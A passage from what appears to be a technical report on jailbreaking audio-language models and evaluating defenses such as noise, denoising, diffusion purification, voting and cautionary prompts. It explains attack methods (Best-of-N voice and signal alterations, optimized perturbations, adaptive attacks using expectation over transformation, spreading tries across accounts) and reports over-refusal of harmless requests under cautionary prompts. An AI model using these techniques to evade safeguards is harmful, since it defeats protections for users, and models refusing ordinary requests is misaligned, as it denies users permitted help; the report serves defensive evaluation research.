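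### Best of 20 on ten open models

Feng and colleagues ran two versions of the attack on newer models, with 100 harmful requests and up to 20 tries for each. Acoustic Best-of-N is the attack with varied synthetic voices described earlier. Signal Best-of-N alters one English recording with audio software. The alterations include changes in speed, pitch and echo. They also include white noise, resampling, and MP3 and Opus compression, all of which defenders use as purifiers.

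The table gives the averages across ten models.

| Defense | Acoustic Best-of-N success | Signal Best-of-N success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield guard | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Cautionary system prompt | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

The prompt stopped far more of these attacks than the guard did, but on one model, MOSS-Audio-4B, it raised the acoustic attack's success rate from 12% to 22%. However, that model already refused 56% of harmless requests without the prompt.

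The acoustic attack also translates many of the requests, so some of its higher success may come from weaker safety training in other languages. Its higher success therefore doesn't show that changing the voice is more dangerous than changing the recording.

The signal results are more relevant to purification. The models generated text without randomness, so the additional successes came from the altered audio. The speech in the recordings also remained clear, with Whisper averaging a 1.9% word error rate on a sample of 160 altered recordings. The study can't identify which changes are the most dangerous, because it usually applied several at once and didn't test them separately.

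The chance of success also varied widely. Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the requests. If each of the 20 versions had an independent 7.1% chance, 77% of the attacks would have succeeded, but only 22.3% did. Much of the variation was between models. The signal attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 62% on Audio Flamingo 3, but only from 0% to 1% on Qwen3-Omni.

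### Searching for changes instead of sampling them

An attacker can also use earlier answers to choose the next change. Song, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) with AJailBench, a collection of 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud by synthetic voices. Their program adjusted the type and strength of changes to features such as speed, pitch and background noise to make the model's answer as unlike a refusal as possible. To keep the words intelligible, they limited each change to a range that human listeners had approved.

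Altering the recordings raised the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase on all five models tested. For example, it rose from 23.5% to 31.4% on GPT-4o and from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper treats this as evidence that small changes in sound weaken safety.

Its other measurements are less clear. According to a judge based on GPT-4o, the share of answers that violated a safety policy fell on all five models, from 35.0% to 24.9% on GPT-4o. The answers also became less relevant to the requests. The altered audio may have confused the models, since the search rewarded any answer that didn't resemble a refusal, even an irrelevant one. However, the judge's average score for harmfulness rose slightly on four of the models.

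The fall in policy violations may be unreliable because the comparison may use different sets of requests before and after the search. Its violation rates for unaltered recordings exactly match the paper's averages for the full collection, but its other scores for those recordings don't.

Counting refusal phrases can overstate the success of other attacks too. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* compared this method with a language-model judge on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that counting phrases gave higher success rates. The problem may be worse when the attacker makes many tries, because one mislabeled answer is enough for the attack to count as a success.

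### Limiting the number of tries

A service can limit how many requests each user sends, which would slow down an attack that needs thousands of tries. But Feng and colleagues needed only 20 altered recordings, which took about 25 seconds to send and judge.

An attacker can also make each try more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a spoken introduction optimized to weaken refusals. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the combination needed 31 tries to match the success rate that random changes alone reached in 6,000. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it needed 24. A limit on tries low enough to stop this attack would interrupt many ordinary conversations, and an attacker could still spread the tries over several accounts.

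The service could also detect repeated requests by transcribing each recording and looking for wording it recently refused. The low word error rate in Feng and colleagues' signal attack suggests that the transcripts of most altered versions would nearly match. To catch the acoustic attack, the service would have to compare meanings across ten languages. It would also need to tolerate some repetition, since people often repeat themselves when an assistant mishears them or wrongly refuses. Neither study tested rate limits or repeat detection, so it isn't clear how many attackers these defenses would stop or how many other users they would block.

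### Voting and fixed transformations

Taking a majority vote across noisy copies of each request makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that successful recordings produced a harmful answer an average of 15% of the time when resent. If each of ten noisy copies independently had that chance, a majority would be harmful only 0.14% of the time. Most of the successful recordings would probably fail against such a vote. But some worked far more often than average, and an attacker could keep searching for one that succeeds on most copies. Voting would therefore increase the number of tries an attacker needs, but it would also multiply the defender's computation by ten for every user.

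A defender can also replace random changes with canonical ones, which convert different versions of a request to the same standard form. For example, setting every recording to the same volume undoes an attacker's volume changes, and trimming silence undoes added pauses. Compressing every recording at a fixed bit rate is equally predictable, but it isn't canonical, because two versions of a request usually still differ afterward.

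The most thorough canonical transformation transcribes the request and reads it out in one standard voice, so all recordings with the same transcript reach the model as the same audio. If the model also answers without randomness, 20 altered versions with the same transcript give the attacker only one try. A transcription error or a translation still gives the attacker a new try, because it changes the transcript. If the defender adds fresh noise to the standard voice, the attacker gets a new try with every request.

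## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Researchers often test a purifier on recordings that an attacker optimized against the unprotected model. That attacker had no reason to look for perturbations that would survive the purifier. A low attack success rate on these recordings shows that the purifier breaks those perturbations, but not how hard it would be to find others that survive it.

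The frequency tests by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest how much an attacker can gain by knowing the defense. Deleting half of the frequency range from finished perturbations stopped nearly all the attacks, but perturbations optimized to use only about half of the available times and frequencies usually worked. The comparison is rough because the first restriction applied only to frequency and the second applied to both time and frequency. Tighter restrictions made attacks less successful, and perturbations confined to one or two bands worked between 0% and 40% of the time.

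Defenses for text models have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. None of the 12 processes audio. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers set no tight limit on computation and chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense, so their results show that these defenses can be beaten, but not how little computation that takes.

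### When the gradient is the problem

An attack designed around a defense can also fail even though the defense is weak. Gradient attacks need a gradient that points toward inputs that beat the defense. If a purifier spoils the gradient, the optimization fails, but such inputs may still exist and another method may find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients obfuscated. A robust defense leaves few or no inputs that beat it within the allowed perturbation size.

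"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of unreliable gradients, all of which occur in audio purifiers. Some steps, such as the rounding in MP3 or a neural codec, have no useful derivative. Random noise makes the gradient different on every run. A long chain of network evaluations, as in a diffusion purifier, can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode.

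Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference that were said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly. Three of the broken defenses resemble audio purifiers. The table gives the share of attacked images that the protected network still classified correctly, in the original evaluation and under the new attack.

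| Image defense | Closest audio defense | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, cropping and similar changes (best of five) | MP3, filtering | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Resampling at a random rate | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image with a generative model | Diffusion purification | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its claims held up.

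The paper also lists five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation falls short of 100%.

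Peri and colleagues' adaptive attack on the added-noise defense succeeded only 68.2% of the time even though it had no loudness limit, which suggests that a stronger attack would do better.

The absence of these five signs doesn't prove that a defense is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases. The paper is about defenses that inject random noise into an image network, so its warning is relevant to noise flooding and smoothing.

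### Averaging over the defender's random changes

Suppose the defender alters each recording with a random change t, such as fresh noise. The attacker may know the distribution T from which the changes come, but can't know which change the next run will use. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether a perturbation works on average. With f as the model and L as the attacker's loss, the quantity to minimize is

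$$J(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta))\big)\big]$$

This is expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the evaluator can estimate it from k random draws:

$$\nabla J(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L\big(f(t_i(x+\delta))\big)$$

The gradient from each draw is the true average plus a random error. Errors from independent draws partly cancel, so averaging k of them shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k. Suppose the true gradient for one audio sample is 1 and the error from a single draw has a standard deviation of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average has the right sign 58% of the time with one draw, 84% with 25, and 98% with 100. With one draw, the attack does barely better than guessing, so an evaluator could mistake its failure for evidence that the defense is robust.

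The attack also has to make new random draws at each step. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the random resizing in the table, tested it with an attack optimized on a small, fixed set of resizings. They called a broader attack computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one by sampling from the whole distribution. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

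Averaging helps only if the attacker averages over the right changes. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* tested this with re-recorded versions of the "Hey Qwen" sound. The sound never worked when it was optimized without random changes, and adding random time shifts and background noise to the optimization didn't help. It worked 70% of the time when optimized with time shifts and randomly deleted frequency bands, and every time with all three changes. An evaluator should likewise average over the changes the defense actually makes.

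### Steps without a usable gradient

The rounding inside an MP3 coder, like the rounding of audio tokens, has no usable gradient. Evaluators therefore run the real MP3 coder forward and use a smooth approximation only to estimate the gradient. They judge success on the real coder's output, so a poor approximation can weaken the attack but can't produce false successes.

The simplest approximation treats the coder as if it passed the audio through unchanged. This is reasonable when the output closely follows the input, and it was enough to defeat JPEG compression of images. It works less well for coders that rebuild the waveform from a compact description, because the new samples can differ greatly from the originals even when the two sound alike.

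The choice of approximation also affects comparisons between defenses. Kayhan and Yan used the simplest one for both their gated diffusion purifier and the rounding of sample values. That approximation suits rounding, which barely changes each value, but it ignores everything the diffusion model does. Their comparison therefore probably favors the diffusion purifier, which still did worse than rounding on one of the two detectors.

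### WaveGuard

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) ran an unusually detailed adaptive test of audio transformations in *WaveGuard*. They tested speech recognition, mainly DeepSpeech, which predates current audio-language models. WaveGuard is a detector that transcribes a recording before and after transforming it, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much.

The researchers tried five transformations. Three are simple: resampling to a lower rate and back, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and turning down the lowest and highest frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech. Mel inversion computes a mel spectrogram and estimates a waveform from it with a conventional algorithm instead of a neural vocoder. Linear predictive coding represents each 25-millisecond window as the settings of a filter modeled on the human vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter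 to produce new speech.

All five worked well against attacks made for unprotected recognizers. On an even mix of ordinary and attacked recordings, the detector was right 95% to 100% of the time when the attacker aimed for a chosen phrase, and 83% to 92% of the time against a universal perturbation that only had to garble the transcript.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the transformation, including the random numbers used in linear predictive coding. The attacker tried to make both transcripts match a chosen phrase, such as a command to open a malicious website. The attack ran for 5,000 steps on each of 100 recordings and reduced the permitted perturbation every time it succeeded. The table gives perturbation sizes as a percentage of full volume. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

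| Transformation | Largest perturbation allowed | Average perturbation found | Detector accuracy | Chosen phrase after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.25% | – | – |
| Filtering | 1.5% | 0.28% | 50% | 72% |
| Rounding | 1.5% | 0.66% | 50% | 81% |
| Resampling | 1.5% | 1.0% | 50% | 78% |
| Mel inversion | 1.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.5% | 1.5% | 86% | 0% |
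| Mel inversion | 3.1% | 3.1% | 84% | 0% |
| Linear predictive coding | 3.1% | 3.1% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Mel inversion | 12.2% | 7.5% | 50% | 31% |
| Linear predictive coding | 12.2% | 6.6% | 50% | 73% |

Small perturbations defeated the simple transformations. To defeat mel inversion or linear predictive coding, the attacker needed perturbations more than 6 times as large as for any of the simple transformations, and more than 25 times as large as for the unprotected recognizer. These larger perturbations peaked 15 to 17 dB below the peak of the speech, which is clearly audible. For comparison, the researchers give about 31 dB as the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

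These ratios may overstate the defense. Hussain and colleagues tested no limits between 3.1% and 12.2%, and a better attack might succeed with less.

Two further experiments show how easily weaker tests could have given misleading results. The first used louder versions of perturbations made for the unprotected recognizer. Even when these reached 24% of full volume, the detector was right at least 98% of the time with either method of rebuilding speech. But an attacker who planned for the defense succeeded with much quieter perturbations.

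Second, they attacked linear predictive coding with the simplest gradient approximation. The detector remained 100% accurate even when the perturbation's peaks were louder than the speech. The attack worked, at 6.6% of full volume, only after the researchers wrote a version of the transformation with proper gradients. Larger perturbations had not made the first attempt more successful, which was one of the warning signs.

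The ratios don't apply directly to purifiers for audio-language models. A purifier passes on only the transformed audio, so an attacker has one output to control, while WaveGuard's attacker had to control two transcripts. Hussain and colleagues argue that speech recognizers are harder to attack than image classifiers because the attacker has to get the whole sequence of words right. A jailbreak is a looser goal than a fixed phrase, since many different answers would count as harmful.

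Rebuilding the waveform doesn't always remove a perturbation either. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes perturbations that people add to their own voices to prevent cloning, so here the attacker is the one who purifies the audio. In a test on one voice-cloning system, speaker verification still rejected over 90% of the clones after filtering or after reconstruction with the Griffin–Lim algorithm. WaveGuard's attackers used the same algorithm in their version of mel inversion.

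### Raising the attacker's cost

Mel inversion forced WaveGuard's attacker to use a louder perturbation but didn't stop the attack. As with added noise, the extra loudness matters mainly when someone else can hear the sound, such as the owner of a voice assistant under attack. WaveGuard's target phrases suit that kind of attack. When the attacker is a user uploading their own recording, the relevant figure is the success rate with no loudness limit.

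Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense isn't more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues say the same of a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day, and contrast it with encryption, which can take more computation to break than anyone has. An attacker may also need to do this computation only once, because a recording that reliably gets through can be reused or shared.

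Making attacks harder can still protect a service in practice, for example by forcing an attacker to send enough queries for the provider to notice. But the attacker will choose the easiest method that works. Making optimized perturbations take a hundred times as much work achieves little if the same person can get the answer by presenting the request as part of a story.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can apply these lessons in five steps:

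1. State what the attacker knows. For a white-box test, this should include the model's weights, the purifier and its settings, and the distribution of any random changes, but not the individual draws.
2. Attack the whole defended system, including file conversion, purification, voting and any guard. Then run the finished recordings through it again with new random draws.
3. Increase the number of steps, and the number of draws per step, until the success rate levels off.
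4. Report success at several perturbation sizes, including no limit, and after different numbers of queries.
5. Add attacks that don't use gradients, and count a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

Rerunning the finished recordings matters because an attack that succeeds during optimization may fail when run again. Chen and colleagues tested 50 requests at two perturbation sizes that they left out of their main results. When they reran the finished attacks, success fell from 84% to 32% at the smaller size and from 76% to 40% at the larger. They didn't find the cause. An evaluator who reported only the second run would still need to find out why success fell, since an attacker might be able to avoid the drop.

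A success rate that has leveled off can also be misleading. In the first attack on linear predictive coding, the rate leveled off at zero because the gradient was useless. The evaluator should therefore check that the success rate approaches 100% when the size of the perturbation is unlimited.

The last step can change the result considerably. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 requests and another breaks 35, including 15 that the first also breaks. Reporting only the better attack gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%.

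Attacks that don't use gradients are especially useful against purifiers that obstruct gradients. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while more than 500 human participants together succeeded in all of them. For audio, the evaluator could use Feng and colleagues' attack, which uses 20 spoken versions of each request and needs only the model's answers.

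Evaluators should also check the successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues compared their automated judge with a human annotator on 120 answers to attacked recordings. The annotator considered 21 of the answers safe, and the judge labeled 2 of those 21 (9.5%) harmful. If the judge made mistakes at that rate on a defended model, a reported attack success rate of 5% could consist entirely of safe answers mislabeled as harmful. The error rate may differ once a defense changes the answers, so the hand check has to include answers from the defended system.

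The table applies the protocol to the main audio defenses. The last column names the test that would add most to the existing evidence.

| Defense | Study and system | Attacker | Result | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise at 24 dB | Peri and colleagues, audio-language model | Knew the defense; 100 steps | 68.2% success, with perturbations averaging 10 dB SPR | More steps, with several noisy copies at each |
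| Resampling, spectral gating, EnCodec | *Attacker's Noise*, Qwen2-Audio | Did not prepare for these defenses | 0–100% success, depending on the defense and setting | An attack optimized through each defense |
| MP3 | *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Qwen2-Audio | Prepared for compression | 74–90% success | Jailbreaks instead of one chosen sentence |
| Filtering, rounding, resampling | Hussain and colleagues, speech recognition | Knew the defense; 5,000 steps | Defeated at 0.3–1% of full volume | The same test on an audio-language model |
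| Mel inversion, linear predictive coding | Hussain and colleagues, speech recognition | Knew the defense; 5,000 steps | Defeated at 7–8% of full volume | Limits between 3% and 12% |
| Diffusion (AudioPure) | Wu and colleagues, spoken digits | Knew the defense; full gradients; leveled off after about 70 steps | 84% of digits correct at 0.2% of full volume | Spoken requests to an audio-language model |
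| Gated diffusion | Kayhan and Yan, deepfake detection | Knew the defense; approximate gradients; 20 steps | Error rates with and without the attack add up to 25% on one detector, at 0.5% of full volume | Better gradients and more steps |
| Voting on transcripts | Olivier and Raj, speech recognition | Knew the defense; averaged 16 noisy runs | 59% word error rate at 25 dB SPR | Voting on answers from an audio-language model |

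Added noise is the only defense in the table that was tested against an attacker who knew about it and wanted harmful answers from an audio-language model. The other defenses were tested on different tasks or against attackers who hadn't prepared for them. EnCodec would be a good defense to test next because it did best on Qwen2-Audio, but only against a sound that the researchers hadn't optimized to survive it. Most of the codec is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so an evaluator would need to approximate the gradient only for the rounding step.

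## What purification costs ordinary users

Most people who talk to an audio-language model aren't attacking it, but a purifier alters their recordings too. This may cause misheard words, worse answers or a longer wait. The fullest measurements of these effects on an audio-language model come from Djanibekov and colleagues, who tested a denoiser and three levels of white noise on Qwen2-Audio.

### Denoising and white noise on Qwen2-Audio

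They measured word error rates on LibriSpeech's easier and harder test sets. They also tested a tenth of AIR-Bench Chat, a collection of open-ended questions about speech, music and other audio, and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of attacked recordings that their judge counted as failed jailbreaks. Noise levels are in units of 1/255 of full volume.

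| Defense | Word error rate, easier speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Chat score | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 | 20.5% |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 | 99.2% |
| White noise, 5/255 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 | 97.6% |
| White noise, 15/255 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 | 98.6% |
| White noise, 25/255 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 | 95.9% |

The denoiser did better than every level of added noise on every measure. It added less than 1 wrong word per hundred on easier speech and about 1.5 on harder speech, while the quietest noise added almost 5 and 16, respectively. Louder noise caused far more errors and stopped at most one more attack per hundred than the quietest noise did.

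One weakness of the 99.2% result is that the string-matching judge can count broken output as safe. Another defense in the same study, which added a constant to some activations in the audio encoder, scored 100% while raising the word error rate on easier speech to 86%. The denoiser's result is more believable because Qwen2-Audio still transcribed denoised speech well and gave reasonable answers in the chat test.

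The other, more important weakness is that the attackers optimized their perturbations against the unprotected model, so the 99.2% figure applies only to attackers who don't expect a denoiser.

### Is the noise simply louder than in SpeechGuard?

Peri and colleagues concluded that noise had little effect on usefulness, while Djanibekov and colleagues concluded that it does serious damage. One possible reason is the louder noise in the second study, about 19 dB at the quietest setting and 5 dB at the loudest, compared with 24 dB for Peri and colleagues' loudest. These estimates assume uniform noise between −a and a, which has a typical amplitude of a/√3, and speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1:

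$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{0.1\sqrt{3}}{a}$$

The middle setting comes to about 9 dB. If the stated values are instead the standard deviations of Gaussian noise, each figure is about 5 dB lower.

Loudness seems to explain the transcription errors. The error rate on easier speech nearly quadrupled between 19 and 5 dB. In a separate test that fits this pattern, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, added Gaussian noise to medical speech at an amplitude of 0.017, or about 15 dB under the same assumption. Whisper's error rate rose by 10 points. Qwen2-Audio's rose by 5 points at 19 dB and 13 points at 9 dB.

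The difference in answer quality is less clear. The quietest noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's chat score by 12%, while the share of helpful answers from Peri and colleagues' models fell by an average of 12% at 60 dB and 16% at 30 dB. A grade out of 10 and a count of helpful answers are different measures, but there is no evidence here that Qwen2-Audio's answers declined more at the quietest setting. The two papers disagree partly because one describes a loss of this size as minor and the other doesn't. Peri and colleagues reported no word error rates with noise, so the two studies can't be compared on transcription.

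The choice of test recordings also affects how much a defense appears to reduce intelligibility. Djanibekov and colleagues added the loudest noise to their harmful requests, which were read by synthetic voices, and transcribed them with Whisper. Whisper's error rate was between 0.3% and 4.0%, depending on the topic, compared with Qwen2-Audio's 27.88% on LibriSpeech. The systems differ, but short requests in a clear synthetic voice are also easier to recognize than long sentences read by many people. A defender who checked intelligibility only on the safety-test requests could miss most of the damage.

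### Quiet voices and harder speech

Noise of a fixed amplitude degrades quiet speech more than loud speech. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the lowest noise setting in the table gives an SNR of 5 dB, the same as an average speaker gets at the highest setting. Scaling the noise to each recording, as Peri and colleagues did, corrects for differences between speakers but not for a soft word in an otherwise loud sentence.

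Speech that is already hard to recognize also loses more accuracy. The quietest noise multiplied Qwen2-Audio's errors by 2.7 on the easier test set and by 4.1 on the harder one. These figures are for read English, so they don't directly measure the effect on people with speech impairments or strong accents. They do suggest that an average over clear recordings would understate that effect. Chondhekar and colleagues cite research by Rai and colleagues on how denoising could introduce or amplify demographic biases in speech recognition.

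### Recordings that are already noisy

Chondhekar and colleagues tested whether a denoiser helps people who speak in noisy places, using 500 recordings of mock medical consultations in Indian English. They added background sounds from hospitals, short noises such as beeps and slamming doors, or Gaussian noise, each at three levels. They transcribed every recording with and without first applying MetricGAN+, a neural denoiser trained to improve how speech sounds to people.

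Two of the four systems the researchers tested resemble the models this report covers. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts audio directly, and Parrotlet-a connects Whisper's encoder to a medical language model. The table gives word error rates for the loudest hospital noise, at 10 dB SNR, and the loudest Gaussian noise. The researchers standardized numbers, units and contractions before counting errors.

| System | Hospital noise | Hospital noise, denoised | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise, denoised |
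|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 22.5% |

Denoising increased errors in all 40 combinations of system and recording condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. Even with no added noise, the increase was 1.3 to 3.2 points. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that modern recognizers may no longer need denoising because they were trained on huge collections of noisy recordings. They also suggest that denoisers leave artifacts that people don't notice but that were rare in the recognizers' training data.

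These results cover one denoiser and artificially mixed noise, and other denoisers have done better. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) describes one that cut errors by more than 30% on a standard test of noisy speech. It also describes a study in which recognizers sometimes did better on the original noisy audio than on the denoised version. The result depends on both the denoiser and the model, so a defender has to test the combination they plan to use.

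Cleaning up defensive noise with an ordinary speech enhancer may also make transcription worse. In the Gaussian columns, Whisper made three times as many errors after the cleaning as before it. A diffusion purifier may avoid this because its network has trained on exactly the kind of noise it has to remove.

### Losses that word error rate misses

A modern recognizer can guess a damaged word from the words around it. If a purifier erases the "f" in "turn off the kitchen lights", the transcript may still be perfect. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared recognizers with human listeners on speech processed by enhancement software. Recognizers that were trained on large amounts of noisy speech and could model likely wording matched people's errors better than simpler ones did. But the same abilities can keep their error rates from reflecting damage to the sound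 itself. Word error rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people would understand purified speech, but a poor measure of how much else the purifier removed.

Speaker identity is the best measured of these other losses. In tests by Bai and colleagues, adding plain Gaussian noise to ordinary recordings more than doubled a speaker verifier's errors. An audio-language model that has to tell family members apart, or work out who said what in a meeting, could likewise lose accuracy even if its transcripts stayed correct.

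People may also ask whether a recording is real or synthetic. A purifier could leave every word unchanged and still erase the traces of synthesis that concerned Kayhan and Yan.

The evidence on music, environmental sounds and emotion is weaker. AIR-Bench Chat includes music, but Djanibekov and colleagues report only a single average score, so the drop from 6.77 to 6.28 after denoising could be a small loss everywhere or a large one on a few kinds of question. A large loss on a few kinds is plausible because a denoiser can remove a steady hum, rain or a sustained chord as background noise. If a user asks why their refrigerator hums, for example, the model might receive a recording with the hum removed. Separate scores for speech, music and other sounds would show where the loss occurs, without extra testing.

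Refusal rates don't measure any of these problems, because a purifier is more likely to make a model answer the wrong question than refuse to answer. They suit cautionary prompts, which make models refuse ordinary users' requests.

### Noise suppression that is already there

The recording a defender receives may differ from what the microphone picked up. Chondhekar and colleagues develop a medical transcription product that people mostly use on computers with a single microphone. They report that the operating system often applies noise suppression or echo cancellation by default, and that this processing was designed to make speech sound better to people. This is one company's account, and they don't name the operating systems, say how strong the filters are, or mention any security purpose for them.

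A defender shouldn't count this processing as protection, because it runs on the user's device, where an attacker can turn it off or bypass it by sending an audio file. It may weaken a sound that someone plays near another person's phone, but only if the sound resembles what the filter removes, and an attacker can buy the same phone to test whether it does.

A device's built-in noise suppression affects how much a purifier degrades speech. If the device has already removed some quiet consonants, a second denoiser can make the speech even harder to recognize. Tests on LibriSpeech don't include this double processing. Defenders should therefore test with audio captured through the real product, on several devices, with the built-in suppression on and off.

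### A latency budget

Suppose a system normally starts speaking 0.4 seconds after a five-second question, which is close to the theoretical figure for the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni. Generating 80,000 random numbers and adding them to the recording takes about a millisecond on an ordinary computer. Bai and colleagues' learned noise takes a little longer. Its real-time factor (processing time divided by recording length) is as low as 0.014, or 0.07 seconds for this question.

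A vote over ten complete answers is much slower, even if the defender has enough hardware to generate them all at once, because the system can't start speaking until it has counted the votes. In tests by Feng and colleagues, answers to requests that every model answered took an average of 5.4 seconds to generate and 1.0 second to judge, so the user would wait more than six seconds for the first word. Producing the ten answers one after another would take about a minute. Voting only on the opening of the answer, as RESTA does for text, would shorten the wait.

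Diffusion purification delays the model's start. Wu and colleagues timed AudioPure on recordings of about one second. Classification took 0.10 seconds without the purifier, 0.55 with one diffusion step, 1.02 with three and 2.68 with ten. If processing time grows in proportion to recording length, three steps would delay the answer to a five-second question by about 4.6 seconds.

| Defense | Added processing | Earliest first word | Runs of the language model |
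|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4 s | 1 |
| One noisy copy | About 0.001 s | 0.4 s | 1 |
| Learned noise | 0.07 s | 0.5 s | 1 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.3 s | 2.7 s | 1 |
| AudioPure, three steps | 4.6 s | 5.0 s | 1 |
| Vote over ten answers, all at once | 5.9 s | 6.3 s | 10 |
| Vote over ten answers, one by one | 63 s | 63 s | 10 |

The timings come from different machines and models, so only the large differences mean much.

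A diffusion purifier is slow despite its small network because it processes every one of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound, while Qwen2-Audio's language model receives only about 25 vectors. The purifier in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) has 6.91 million parameters, about a thousandth of Qwen2-Audio's 8.2 billion. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication per position, a single diffusion step needs about 110 billion multiplications for each second of sound, and the language model needs about 205 billion. Three diffusion steps therefore take more computation than running the language model on the same audio.

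A system could start purifying while the user is still talking. With three steps, AudioPure takes 0.92 seconds per second of speech, so it would barely keep up. Its network also processes each sample using the sound before and after it. With the layer settings given in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, each step uses about 0.8 seconds of later sound, so some of the work has to wait until the user stops. The remaining delay might be one or two seconds.

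Replacing the separate steps with a single one would save more time. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) does this for photographs and takes 0.1 seconds per image, regardless of how much noise it adds. We would still need to test whether a version for speech loses words and whether it resists attackers who know about it.

Simple audio effects aren't always quick either. Feng and colleagues needed 33 seconds to prepare the 20 altered recordings for their signal attack, or about 1.7 seconds each. A defender who chains several such effects should time the whole chain.

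Heavy use makes every delay longer, and a ten-copy vote adds to the load by turning one user's question into ten requests. The defender should measure delays at the busiest time of day and report the slowest 5% as well as the average.

As with the guard model, a shorter average delay isn't always an improvement. In Feng and colleagues' tests, refusals averaged 78 tokens and full answers 276, so a purifier that causes mistaken refusals may lower the average delay. Comparing delays only for requests that get a proper answer both with and without the purifier avoids this error.

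### Setting an acceptable cost

A defender should decide how much loss for ordinary users is acceptable before looking at any attack results, because a drop in attack success from 80% to 1% can make almost any damage seem worthwhile. They can first collect ordinary requests in the groups that matter for their product, such as clear, accented, quiet or noisy speech, and questions about music, sounds or a speaker's mood. They then run every request through the unprotected system twice and compare the two runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

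Each group of users needs its own limit on added errors. Suppose a purifier adds 0.5 wrong words per hundred for 90% of users and 16 wrong words per hundred for the other 10%. The average increase is only about two words per hundred, but the product barely works for one user in ten. A defender might allow at most one extra wrong word per hundred in any group, one extra bad answer per hundred, and half a second of delay. A dictation service for doctors would need a stricter limit on wrong words, while a service that answers questions about uploaded recordings could accept a longer delay.

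Small losses take large tests to detect. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 30 get a worse answer with the purifier and 20 get a better one. The net loss is one answer per hundred, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 2.4, which is too wide to establish whether the purifier stays under a limit of one per hundred. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the interval narrows to a loss of between 0.6 and 1.4, which still includes losses above the limit.

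The defender should compare attack success rates only after finding the settings that meet every limit, and should measure those rates against attackers who know about the purifier. Converting the rates into counts makes the tradeoff easier to judge. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary requests and 50 attacks a day. A purifier that spoils 1% of ordinary answers and stops 40 of the attacks spoils 250 ordinary answers for every attack it stops. That could be a good trade if the attacks would have made a voice assistant open someone's front door, and a bad one if they would have produced a rude sentence.

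If no setting meets the limits, the defender can purify only the riskier inputs, such as recordings sent to a model that can use tools or accounts. The defender also needs to keep measuring how purification affects users after launch, because users, devices and models change. One way is to also run the model on the unpurified recording in the background, compare the two answers, and send the user only the answer to the purified recording. This is safer than skipping purification for a random 1% of requests, because an attacker who kept trying would eventually land in that 1%.

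## Purification compared with training the model

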